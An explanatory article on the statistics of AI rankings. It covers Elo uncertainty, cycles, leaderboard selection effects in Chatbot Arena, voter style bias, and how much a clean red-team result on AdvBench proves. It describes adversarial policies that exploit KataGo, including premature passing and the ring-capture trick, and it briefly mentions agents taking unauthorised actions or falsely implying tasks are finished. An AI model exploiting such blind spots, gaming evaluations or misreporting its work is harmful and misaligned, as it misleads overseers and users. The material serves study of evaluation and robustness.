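A player who wins 95 games out of 100 has an estimated lead of 511 points, and one who wins 99 has an estimated lead of 798. Those four extra wins raise the estimate by 287 points, whereas going from 50 wins to 54 raises it by only 28.

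The reason lies in the shape of the Elo curve. A win rate p implies a lead of

d = 400 log₁₀(p / (1 − p))

and a small error in p produces an error in d that is about 174 / (p(1 − p)) times as large. Over n games, chance gives the observed win rate a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). Multiplying the two gives the standard error of the lead:

174 / √(n p(1 − p))

The information in one game is p(1 − p), where p is one player's probability of winning. It is largest when the players are equally matched and shrinks towards zero as one of them becomes certain to win.

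| True win rate | Lead in points | Information per game | Standard error over 100 games | Games needed to match 100 even ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 35 | 100 |
| 76% | 200 | 0.18 | 41 | 137 |
| 91% | 400 | 0.083 | 60 | 303 |
| 95% | 511 | 0.048 | 80 | 526 |
| 99% | 798 | 0.0099 | 175 | 2,525 |

At a 99% win rate, even the standard error is only a rough guide. A player whose true win rate is 99% has a 37% chance of winning all 100 games, and the formula then gives an infinite lead. A perfect score shows only that the lead probably exceeds some minimum, which for 100 wins is about 607 points at 95% confidence. The rating system rightly gives little credit for such wins, but these wins don't reliably distinguish a strong player from a much stronger one.

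### Results that go round in a circle

A single rating per player can't represent some patterns of results, however many games are played. Suppose A beats B 75% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 75% of the time. If every pair meets equally often, each player wins half its games, so all three get the same rating. These ratings predict 50% for every match, which is wrong by 25 percentage points. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives rock, paper, scissors as the classic example of such a cycle.

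An uneven schedule makes the ratings worse. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that when win rates don't fit a single scale, the final ratings depend on how often each pair meets. In the example, suppose A and C never play. A's results put it 191 points above B, and B's put it 191 above C, so A leads C by 382 points. The ratings then give A a 90% chance of beating C, when it would really win 25% of the time. If A and B are the pair that never meet, B comes top and A comes last. An organiser could put any of the three in first place by choosing the fixtures.

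Voting can produce cycles even if every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three models A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two-thirds of voters then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a mixture of consistent orderings may also explain why a single language model's choices look inconsistent. *ELSPR* (2025) reports that recent studies found significant cycles in GPT-4's verdicts when it acted as a judge, and that rewording its instructions brought only limited improvement.

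Chess has a milder version of the problem. *CHSM8* (2026) rated several chess models by their results against a version of Stockfish weakened by deliberate mistakes. One of the paper's own models was rated 1890, below two rivals at 2001 and 2021. Those ratings predict scores of about 35% and 32% against the two rivals, but the model scored 57.5% and 56.1%. How well a model punished one engine's deliberate mistakes was a poor guide to how well it played against other models.

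Ratings can put players in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) describes a game in which player 1 narrowly beats both of the others, while player 2 beats player 3 easily. If player 1 wins 55% of its games against each opponent, player 2 wins 95% against player 3, and every pair plays equally often, then player 2 wins more games in total and gets a rating about 77 points higher than player 1's. The ratings predict that player 2 will win 61% of its games against player 1, but it wins 45%.

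Here a player has gained first place by beating a weak opponent, which the correction should prevent. When everyone plays everyone equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit always ranks players by their total wins. It can discount easy wins only when some players have had easier schedules than others, and in this example the schedules differ only because players don't face themselves.

### Near-copies of one contestant

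Adding copies of a player, or clones, also changes the schedule. With ten copies of B in the three-player cycle, A and C would each play B's strategy ten times as often as they play each other. A would then lead C by about 280 points, although C still beats A three times out of four.

Lanctot and colleagues give an example without a cycle. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With one copy of each player, a fit predicts that A will beat C in 78% of games, which is already too low. With ten copies of B, they calculate that the prediction falls to about 63%, because most of the games are now close games against a copy of B, and the fit gives A and C closer ratings. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested a range of ranking methods on simulated data and found that adding copies generally increased the error in ranking the original contestants.

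Prompts can be redundant too. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, simulated developers who kept releasing whichever new model would get the highest Elo rating. The models came to specialize in the skill that the prompts tested most often and were weaker in others. A rating reflects average performance, so improving at the most common kind of prompt raises it fastest.

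In a large arena, a clone affects its rivals' ratings much less than these small examples suggest. Hays, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, proved that this effect shrinks as votes accumulate. They separated it from a second effect, which they compare to buying another lottery ticket because each copy gets its own random set of votes and the developer benefits from whichever copy is luckiest. They showed that submitting another copy for this second effect can be worthwhile even if the Bradley–Terry model describes voters perfectly.

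Ratings at the top of the table are close enough for luck to affect the order. When Hays and colleagues wrote, Arena's first-ranked model beat the twentieth only 58% of the time, which is a lead of 56 points, or about 3 points per place. A model with 5,000 votes in close matches has a standard error of about 5 points. If two identical copies of such a model were entered, the higher-scoring one would on average score nearly 3 points above their true rating, enough to gain about one place. Close matches give the most information per vote, but a few points decide the order of models that are so evenly matched.

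### The order of games and gaps in the schedule

In an Elo system that updates after every game, later results count for more. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings and play each other ten times. If A wins the first five games and B the last five, B finishes about 50 points ahead when K, the maximum rating change per game, is 32, and about 1 point ahead when K is 4.

Boubdir and colleagues tested how the order of games affects ratings by reshuffling the same 1,000 results many times. The order hardly mattered when one model won at least 60% of the games, but when the two were nearly equal, a single ordering could rank the worse one higher. They recommend averaging the ratings over at least 100 random orders.

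A small K reduces the swings in ratings but delays the correction for weak opponents. Boubdir and colleagues simulated a case in which A beat B 51% of the time and B beat C 75% of the time. With K at 1, B finished 20 points above A, even after averaging over 100 match orders. Elo discounts a win only when the opponent's rating is low, and all three started with the same rating, so B probably kept collecting nearly full credit for beating C until C's rating had fallen.

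A Bradley–Terry fit ignores the order of games, which is why *SciArena* (2025), a ranking of models on questions about scientific literature, uses one. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) confirms that Arena's current code also uses one, so criticism of order effects no longer applies there. *MedArena* (2026), a ranking based on clinicians' preferences, reports both Bradley–Terry and order-dependent ratings, and describes Bradley–Terry as handling incomplete or unbalanced pairings better.

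Hamilton and colleagues point out that if two groups of players never meet, their ratings can't be compared, because adding 500 points to everyone in one group would fit the results just as well. If 20 even games are the only link between the groups, the estimated gap between them has a standard error of about 78 points, no matter how many games each group plays internally. An arena that retires old models can weaken such links.

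People and Go programs are two groups of this kind. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) compares a version of DeepMind's AlphaZero program with human professionals by working upwards from weaker programs with known human ranks.

| Starting point | AlphaZero's lead over it | Estimated human-scale rating | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GnuGo | 2,099 points | 3174 | About the world's top 300 |
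| Pachi, searching 100,000 steps | 1,230 points | 3419 | About the top 100 |
| Pachi, searching 10,000 steps | 1,868 points | 3813 | Almost equal to the best player, at 3845 |

The three estimates for one program span 639 points. A lead of 1,868 points implies odds of almost 47,000 to 1, so nobody could check it by playing games. Wang and colleagues treated these estimates with caution and looked for a closer comparison. Their comparison, based on the match in which an earlier program, AlphaGo, beat the champion Lee Sedol, suggested that the AlphaZero version was slightly stronger than Lee.

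### The program that beat KataGo and lost to a novice

In the same paper, Wang and colleagues mainly studied KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and it improves its moves by searching ahead. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move. They estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human at 4,096 visits.

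The adversary was a second program trained only to beat KataGo. It played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query the copy's response to any position, but it couldn't read the copy's weights. In its games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first adversary learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing before the outcome was settled, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games it played against this version.

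Researchers trained another adversary against a repaired version of the Go program KataGo. The adversary encouraged KataGo to form a ring around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99%, often until one move before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

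| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the repair | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits, with the repair | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits, without the repair | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits, without the repair | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits, without the repair | 72% | 50 |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes more than an hour on a high-end home computer.

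Yet the adversary plays Go badly. Although it beats KataGo, which beats any amateur, it lost to one of the researchers, a novice, by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On a public Go server, it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

A Bradley–Terry fit to the 97.3% result alone would place the adversary about 620 points above a superhuman program. Its games on the public server give it a beginner's rating. Both ratings fit the games they come from, and they differ only because the opponents differ. Finding a cycle in Go was surprising because earlier researchers had argued that such games become less prone to cycles as players improve.

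Other strong Go programs shared the flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, which even the best humans almost never beat. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from the game records and won 14 out of 15 games against the strongest program on the server. The expert even beat that program after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose.

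KataGo's rating still predicts its results against ordinary players very well, but not its results against someone looking for a weakness. This is because its usual opponents, including the copies of itself it trained against, didn't test it where it is weak.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started a small share of its training games from positions with the ring attack under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 version using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

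*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, KataGo trained for nine rounds against an attacker, each learning to beat the other. The other defence replaced KataGo's neural network with a vision transformer, in case the original design had caused the blind spot. The table shows how new or retrained attackers did.

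| Defended program | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, against a different trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds, against the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds, against a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds, against the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
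| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the separately trained attacker almost stopped winning once the program searched more deeply, whereas the original adversary had still done well against deeper search. But the program's record against the attackers it had trained on was misleading, because with moderate search it typically beat all of them while another version of the ring attack still worked. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute compared with attacking, but none of their defences stopped an attacker that could adapt. The newest network they tested dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how current versions would do.

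### Alternatives and their costs

One remedy is to give each player more than one number. Bertrand and colleagues propose two, u and v, so that player i's chance of beating player j depends on

uᵢvⱼ − vᵢuⱼ

in place of a simple difference. If every v equals 1, this reduces to Elo. With other values it can represent a cycle, or a player who narrowly beats everyone. Bertrand and colleagues found that it predicted results in real games better than Elo did. The cost is that two numbers don't always produce a ranking, and where there is a cycle no ranking would be right. Lanctot and colleagues add that an earlier extension of Elo, which also handles cycles, remains open to manipulation by clones.

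Other proposals borrow from voting theory. One, the maximal lottery, gives each contestant a probability such that a contestant drawn at random would at least break even, on average, against any rival. In the three-player cycle, each gets one-third. Ten copies of B would share B's third, so copying B doesn't raise its combined probability. The lottery is also quick to compute and shows which contestants form a cycle.

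In the Go case, though, it would put KataGo, its adversary and an amateur who can beat the adversary in joint first place. This accurately reflects who beats whom, but is little help to somebody choosing a program to study with.

A related method, Nash averaging, rates models using an equilibrium of a game in which one side picks the models and the other picks the tasks. According to *Deviation Ratings* (2025), this method was a rediscovery of maximal lotteries in a more general form, though some later extensions lost the guarantee against clones. Lanctot and colleagues object that most of the tasks can end up not counting in Nash averaging, because the side choosing them picks the hardest, and that adding or removing a few contestants can change the results a lot.

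Liu, Gemp and colleagues extended the idea to three players, one choosing prompts and two choosing models, and designed ratings that don't change when duplicates are added. Equilibria of such games are hard to compute in the worst case, and there may be several, so someone has to choose which one to use. Voters can understand a win rate much more easily than a rating that depends on that choice.

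Hays and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry model and ask each developer to rank its own models. If the votes disagree with the developer's order, the models in dispute all receive the lowest score among them, so a lucky copy can't rise above an unlucky one. In simulations, this improved the overall ranking even when developers made some mistakes. But the method assumes that one number per model is enough, so it doesn't address cycles.

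Changing the schedule may be simpler than changing the formula. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) studied programs that play Hex and had each pair of programs that were rated together play 1,024 games, swapping colours for half of them, so the schedule had no gaps. Jones also gave the ratings an absolute meaning by setting the top of the scale at zero, using a program that plays small boards perfectly, but notes that the ratings still assumed there were no cycles. This took about 700 million games, which is practical when a graphics processor can play 1,000 a second. An arena with 300 models, however, would need almost 4.5 million human votes to collect 100 for each pair.

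Rating players takes far fewer games when they face opponents of similar strength, since an even game carries 25 times as much information as one that the favourite wins 99% of the time. But this matching also removes direct comparisons between players of very different strength, and Hamilton and colleagues cite evidence that ratings may never settle if organisers keep choosing pairings from the current ratings. It would also have been a poor way to test KataGo, because it would not pair a superhuman program with a 17-kyu beginner. Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had used the ring attack before, although professionals and enthusiasts had been playing KataGo since 2019.

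## Private testing, selective reporting and voter taste in model arenas

A rating formula treats a contestant's results as a fair sample of its performance. In a model arena, companies can test several versions of a model privately and use the scores to choose which to release. They can also train a model to suit the people who vote. Either practice can raise an arena score without making the model more accurate, even if the votes contain no cycles and the schedule has no gaps.

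### Why the best of several scores is too high

Hays and colleagues showed that a company entering several copies of one model benefits from whichever copy is luckiest. Suppose it enters ten identical copies and publishes only the highest score. If each copy collects 3,000 votes in close matches, each score has a standard error of about 6.3 points.

The highest score's expected excess over the true rating is

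s × √(1 − ρ) × m(N)

where s is the standard error of one score, ρ is the correlation between the copies' errors, and m(N) is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard bell curve. That last number is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

| Variants tested | Expected excess if errors are independent | Expected excess if errors correlate at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
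| 2 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 4.9 |
| 27 | 12.7 | 6.3 |
| 50 | 14.3 | 7.1 |

When a company tests similar variants of a model on a fixed exam, they tend to miss the same questions. An unlucky set of questions therefore lowers all their scores together, so the company gains less from chance when it picks the best score. In an arena, each variant gets different prompts and voters, so the chance errors in their scores are almost independent, even for identical copies.

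Real variants also differ in ability, and it is reasonable to choose the best of them. Suppose the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 15 points, and luck adds an error with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. On average, the top scorer will score 25 points above the family's average, with about 21 of those points coming from ability and 4 from luck. Much of the argument about private testing depends on how large each part is.

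### The audit of Chatbot Arena

Singh and colleagues audited Chatbot Arena with records of 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. The arena's public data leave out private models. To find them, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles from the website in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Their answers can be wrong, so the counts of private models are estimates.

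Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes in the arena. Its newest model ranked 19th at the time, according to The Logic. They disclose the affiliation and say they started investigating because one of their models seemed to appear less often than its rivals. Their stake in the ranking is a reason to check their figures carefully, but the organisers have a stake in it too.

Meta had 27 private variants in the arena in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting those on the separate image-understanding leaderboard. Google had 10. The researchers found none from academic labs. A company could withdraw a variant without publishing its score.

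To estimate how much this could raise a score, they simulated a company that tests many variants and publishes the best. Their summary reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, which is inconsistent with the gain of about 50 points from twenty in the main text. By the formula above, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and 27 for the second. The size of the gain therefore depends almost entirely on how much the variants differ, which outsiders don't know.

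As a test, the researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, in the real arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were mostly 20 to 30 points.

Chance could easily produce the 17-point gap between the identical copies, which supports the researchers' point that luck alone can move a model several places. Chance would less often produce the 38-point gap between the two larger models, so voters probably did like one more than the other. One pair is a very rough guide, but if it were typical, the best of ten such versions would score about 50 points above their average, and most of that gain would reflect voters' preferences rather than luck.

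### Unequal data and retired opponents

Companies also learn from the arena's data, and some get much more of it than others. Google and OpenAI each had a model that took part in up to 34% of battles on its busiest day, while the maximum for the smaller company Reka was 3.3%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI together received about 40% of the arena's data. The 83 open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%.

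Old prompts help a company prepare for new ones because users repeat themselves. About 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model on equal amounts of data, but varied the share that came from the arena.

| Share of training data from the arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
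|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts from the arena. Each copy of the model competed on them against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4o as judge. Training on arena data more than doubled the win rate on these prompts but did not improve the score on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, so the model had adapted to one kind of test.

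The arena also retires old models. Singh and colleagues counted 205 that had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list included only 47. They simulated how retiring models can affect ratings when users' interests change. In their example, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% on another, and the arena retires D just before users move to the second task. B's rating still reflects its early wins over D but includes no battles against D on the task where D is stronger.

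In that simulation, retiring D moved B up the ranking and D down. B's record then depends on a badly specified opponent, because its wins came from older prompts but are used to draw a conclusion about the prompts people write now.

### The organisers' reply

The arena's organisers answered most of these points in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The table covers the shorter disputes.

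| Criticism | Organisers' reply | What bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy on private testing was unstated | They had published it in March 2024 | They also promised to state explicitly, in a later version, that companies may test several variants |
| A few large companies got special treatment | Any provider could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and Cohere had tested nine models in 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI | Equal permission doesn't help a developer that doesn't know about it or has only one model to test |
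| Fully open-source models received under 9% of the data | Open models of all kinds made up 40.9% | The audit counts open-weight models separately, and its two figures add up to 38.6%, so the sides nearly agree |
| Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The test used 500 fixed prompts and a model as judge, with no human votes | This is correct, although Arena-Hard's rankings correlate at 98.6% with the arena's |
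| Leading companies' models appear more often | The arena shows the best models more often to give users a better experience | This explains the imbalance but still gives those companies more data |

The March 2024 policy of LMSYS, which then ran the arena, let a provider test an unreleased model anonymously until the model's rating settled or the provider withdrew it (LMSYS, 2024). LMSYS also promised to give the provider the rating and a sample of the votes. It was therefore public that a provider could withdraw a model, even if few people had thought about how a company could use this.

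The main dispute was over the 100-point gain, which LMArena attributed to the spread the researchers had chosen. LMArena ran its own simulation with identical models, starting from real arena data, and found an excess of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table of expected excesses. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the researchers had not separated luck from real differences between models, and that helping a developer find its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

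The organisers are right that luck can't produce 100 points under these conditions. But 11 points could move a model up three or four places near the top, where neighbouring models are only about 3 points apart.

New votes do remove the luck, as the organisers also argue, but only gradually if the old votes still count. An excess of 11 points after 3,000 votes falls to 5.5 after 6,000 votes and to about 1 after 30,000.

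When privately tested models really differ in quality, publishing only the best can give a company an unfair advantage that new votes can't remove. Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose models were slightly weaker on average than a competitor's. The company tested many models and published the best, which outranked the only model the competitor had entered. The ranking correctly placed the better of the two published models first, but a reader would be wrong to conclude that the first company generally builds better models.

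The organisers first responded publicly that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. This response disappointed the software developer Simon Willison because it does not address a company's freedom to test dozens of models, pick the highest scorer and leave the other scores unpublished. Publishing every score would show readers how many attempts a company made to reach a high rank.

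### The Llama 4 case

Another risk is that the tested model differs from the one people can download, as happened with Meta's Llama 4. In April 2025, its Maverick model rose to second place, which confused users, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. The arena version was an experimental one that Meta had customised to appeal to human voters.

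According to Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and training data, when a user asked the experimental model what time it was, it produced bulleted options, bold text and emojis instead of a simple answer.

The arena's organisers responded that Meta's reading of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They released more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to rank the downloadable version and tightened their rules.

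Voters may really have preferred the experimental model, so its high score was not necessarily luck. But that score was weak evidence about the model Meta released to the public, and more votes would only have made the experimental model's score more precise.

### The arena's rules in late 2026

The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, address the Llama 4 problem. To get a score at launch for a model that was available early on the arena, a company must confirm in writing that the same model will go on general release. If the released model differs, the arena removes the model from the ranking until it can test the released version.

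Companies may still test several variants privately before release, subject to the arena's capacity. The arena sends each result privately to the company and then removes the variant. Singh and colleagues had recommended a public limit, such as three variants at a time, and permanent publication of every score, but the rules contain neither. However, once the arena starts testing a model that is already public, the company cannot stop the test or withhold the score.

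A model that a company tested anonymously and then released carries a "preliminary" label until enough new votes arrive. The organisers introduced the label in September 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Their original plan covered only companies that tested more than ten variants in parallel, and it required 2,000 new votes. The final rule covers more models but doesn't specify how many votes are enough.

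The arena now keeps a public list of retired models. It typically gives public models equal chances of appearing, with adjustments for the ranking's integrity and users' experience, and reweights votes to account for unequal appearances. The April 2026 version of its rules listed new and leading models as ones that might appear more often, but the current version does not. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, which tracks the arena's announcements, lists no change to private testing up to 3 December 2026.

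### How many hidden variants a lead can survive

Readers can't correct a score for private testing if they don't know how many variants a company tried. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many variants a company could have tested before its published lead would no longer be convincing.

The significance test divides a model's lead by its standard error. If the company tested only one model, a lead of 1.64 standard errors passes the usual 5% test. If it tested 27 variants, the required lead depends on how similar their scores are. In one illustration, the required lead is 2.31 standard errors if every pair of variants has a correlation of at least 0.86, and 2.68 if the minimum correlation is 0.56. A standard correction that assumes nothing about similarity requires 2.90.

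Yang and Chen applied this method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by exam scores instead of votes. Their main data cover 395 models and 28,659 questions from six exams. The top model led its rival by 2.61 standard errors. If the top model's hidden variants correlated at 0.56 or more, its lead could survive 17 of them by the simplest calculation, but only 8 after allowing for errors in the other estimates. On a later version of the leaderboard, the fourth-ranked model's lead of 3.01 standard errors survived 27 hidden variants under the same assumption.

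Yang and Chen made 394 comparisons between neighbouring models from different providers. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to pass even the test for a single model, which makes no allowance for hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. When hundreds of models are ranked closely together, the gaps between neighbours are usually smaller than the error from the choice of questions. Each exam also counted for one-sixth of the total, so the smallest exams added a disproportionate amount of that error.

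This result means that a claim such as "we overtook the model in 40th place" usually had no statistical support on that leaderboard, whether or not anybody had tested privately. Models next to each other in the ranking may still have differed in quality, and models far apart could differ clearly.

It is hard to judge how similar variants are, because the estimate depends on how the questions are weighted and grouped. Yang and Chen trained five variants of one small model and found a typical correlation of 0.90 across all the questions from two exams. The correlation fell to 0.46 for a score that weighted the exams equally. The variants disagreed more on the smaller exam, which produced about 91% of that score's random error. When they treated the larger exam as a random sample of whole subjects rather than single questions, the correlation rose to 0.92.

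They also examined 135,632 public battles from Chatbot Arena and found that the correlation between scores from the same company was close to zero, partly because different models take part in separate battles. So if the errors in individual scores are equally large, private testing inflates the best score more in an arena than on a shared exam.

### The voter as judge

All these corrections treat the votes as the truth to be estimated, but the voters have no answer key. The user's preference may be all that matters for a birthday poem, but a user who asks a factual question may have asked because they didn't know the answer, and may be unable to tell which model got it right.

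Suppose being correct raises an answer's rating by 100 points, and being longer and better formatted also raises it by 100. A short correct answer would then win only half the votes against a long wrong one. These numbers are invented, but the same problem arose in debate training, where a critic learned to win by writing more.

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to separate the two effects in 2024. They added style to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the log-odds that A beats B became

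ξ_A − ξ_B + γ × (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B) + similar terms for headings, bold text and lists

The coefficient γ measures how much voters reward length. The length difference is divided by the combined length, so a gap of 20 words is large between answers of 40 and 20 words but almost nothing between answers of 520 and 500. ξ measures the model's strength after this adjustment.

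Length mattered far more than the other features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. The original ranking had therefore depended partly on presentation.

The adjusted score is still an imperfect measure of substance. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang point out that length and quality can go together, as when a model explains its reasoning step by step. The adjustment may penalise a model for being helpful in such cases. It also can't correct for features that nobody has measured, such as a confident tone. The right correction may vary by task. The organisers found that style affected votes differently in their search arena, and in August 2025 they went back to unadjusted scores there while they studied why.

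A blog analysis by ascl1u suggests that visible style explains only part of voters' choices. A model using only style features, with no information about the answers' content, distinguished winners from losers with an AUC of 0.656 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Word count was the best predictor, and flattery had no significant effect. The style features left about 96% of the variation in votes unexplained, which ascl1u takes as a sign that quality matters. Some of it must reflect quality, but some must also come from differences between voters and from mood or carelessness.

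There is less evidence on whether voters choose correct answers, and it is more critical. Surge AI reviewed 500 arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, voters chose an answer containing a made-up quote from Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. But Surge AI benefits commercially if buyers distrust free public votes, and a disagreement proves a voter wrong only when the question has a checkable answer. The 52% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often voters are wrong, though it is a reason to test them against known answers.

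Changing how people vote can introduce new biases. In 2026, the organisers began turning some ordinary chats into battles partway through. They found that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to. The organisers added terms for both biases to the rating formula in May.

In their separate ranking of AI agents, the organisers no longer rely on users to notice certain failures because, they explained, users often miss them. Since November 2026, several AI judges have read each sampled session in full, looking for problems such as an agent taking an unauthorised action or wrongly implying that it has finished a task. Users who miss such failures while working with an agent would probably also miss some when comparing two chat answers.

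### Dishonest votes

Voters can also try to change the ranking on purpose. Singh and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and colleagues and by Min and colleagues, which found that people could cheaply identify which anonymous model had written an answer and use their votes to raise or lower its rank. Singh and colleagues did not investigate how often such manipulation happens.

A small share of dishonest votes could change the rankings near the top. If 2% of the votes in a model's battles came from people who always chose it, a model that would otherwise win half its battles would win 51%. That would raise its rating by about 7 points, or roughly two places at the spacing mentioned earlier.

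The arena limits votes from each internet address and screens for bots. Since September 2025 it has also removed votes from people with statistically unusual voting patterns. These filters should catch crude manipulation, but a manipulator who votes honestly most of the time would be much harder to detect.

### What a high rank still supports

A high arena rank is good evidence that the arena's users tend to prefer a model's answers to its current rivals' on the prompts they write. The evidence is stronger if most of the votes came after release and the lead is large. When 50 private variants get 3,000 votes each, luck adds only 11 to 14 points to the top score, so a lead of 100 points must come mostly from something voters can see, whether better answers or a more appealing style.

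A model's exact rank means much less. Arena now publishes a "rank spread" beside each rank, showing the best and worst ranks consistent with the models' margins of error. Suppose three models score 1510, 1504 and 1490, each with a margin of 5 points. The second model's spread is 1 to 2, because its range overlaps the first model's but not the third's. The spread reflects uncertainty from the number of votes, but not the effects of hidden variants or voters' taste in style.

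The rank also reflects the preferences of a particular set of users. When Singh and colleagues wrote, the arena limited prompts to 12,000 characters, and its users skewed towards software developers. One released set of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer.

Someone choosing a model for everyday chat can reasonably start with the leading group and ignore the order within it. A law firm that wants to summarise long contracts could look at the arena's ranking for legal prompts, which the organisers added in November 2025, but that ranking also depends on users' votes. The firm would learn more by trying a few leading models on its own contracts and having lawyers check the summaries for mistakes.

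## What it means when a red team finds nothing

When a red team finds nothing, the system has beaten its testers. The value of that result depends on how likely the testers were to find a flaw if there was one, which depends on how good they were and how often they tried.

### No failures in 520 trials

AdvBench, a widely used public safety test, contains 520 harmful requests. If a model fails to refuse each request independently with probability p, the chance that it refuses all 520 is (1 − p)^520. A model that fails once in a thousand requests would therefore pass the whole test 59% of the time.

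When a test finds no failures, statisticians usually report a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance. The bound is 0.57%, or one failure in 174 requests, after 520 clean trials, and 0.14% after 2,100. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives almost the same answer.

The same bound on a model's failure rate can be reassuring for one harm and useless for another. A model that failed 0.57% of the time would comply with about 5,700 of a million harmful requests. A company might accept that for rude jokes, but not for help with weapons.

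Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how far a clean result should move belief between two failure rates. Kaur assumes that the safer system fails half as often as the riskier one, on the grounds that safety reports claim a 50% reduction more often than any other. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the riskier system passes all 520 trials 59% of the time and the safer one 77% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.77, or 1.3 to 1 in favour of the safer system. Someone who started at even odds should now be only 56% confident that the system is the safer one.

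At rates of 1% and 0.5%, the riskier system would pass only 0.5% of the time and the safer one 7.4%. The same clean result now favours the safer system by almost 14 to 1 and raises confidence from 50% to 93%. The table applies Kaur's formulas to five pairs of rates.

| Failure rates compared | No failures in 520 trials | One failure in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 13.7 to 1 for the safer system | 6.8 to 1 for the safer system |
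| 0.5% and 0.25% | 3.7 to 1 for the safer system | 1.8 to 1 for the safer system |
| 0.2% and 0.1% | 1.7 to 1 for the safer system | 1.2 to 1 for the riskier system |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 1.3 to 1 for the safer system | 1.5 to 1 for the riskier system |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 1.03 to 1 for the safer system | 1.95 to 1 for the riskier system |

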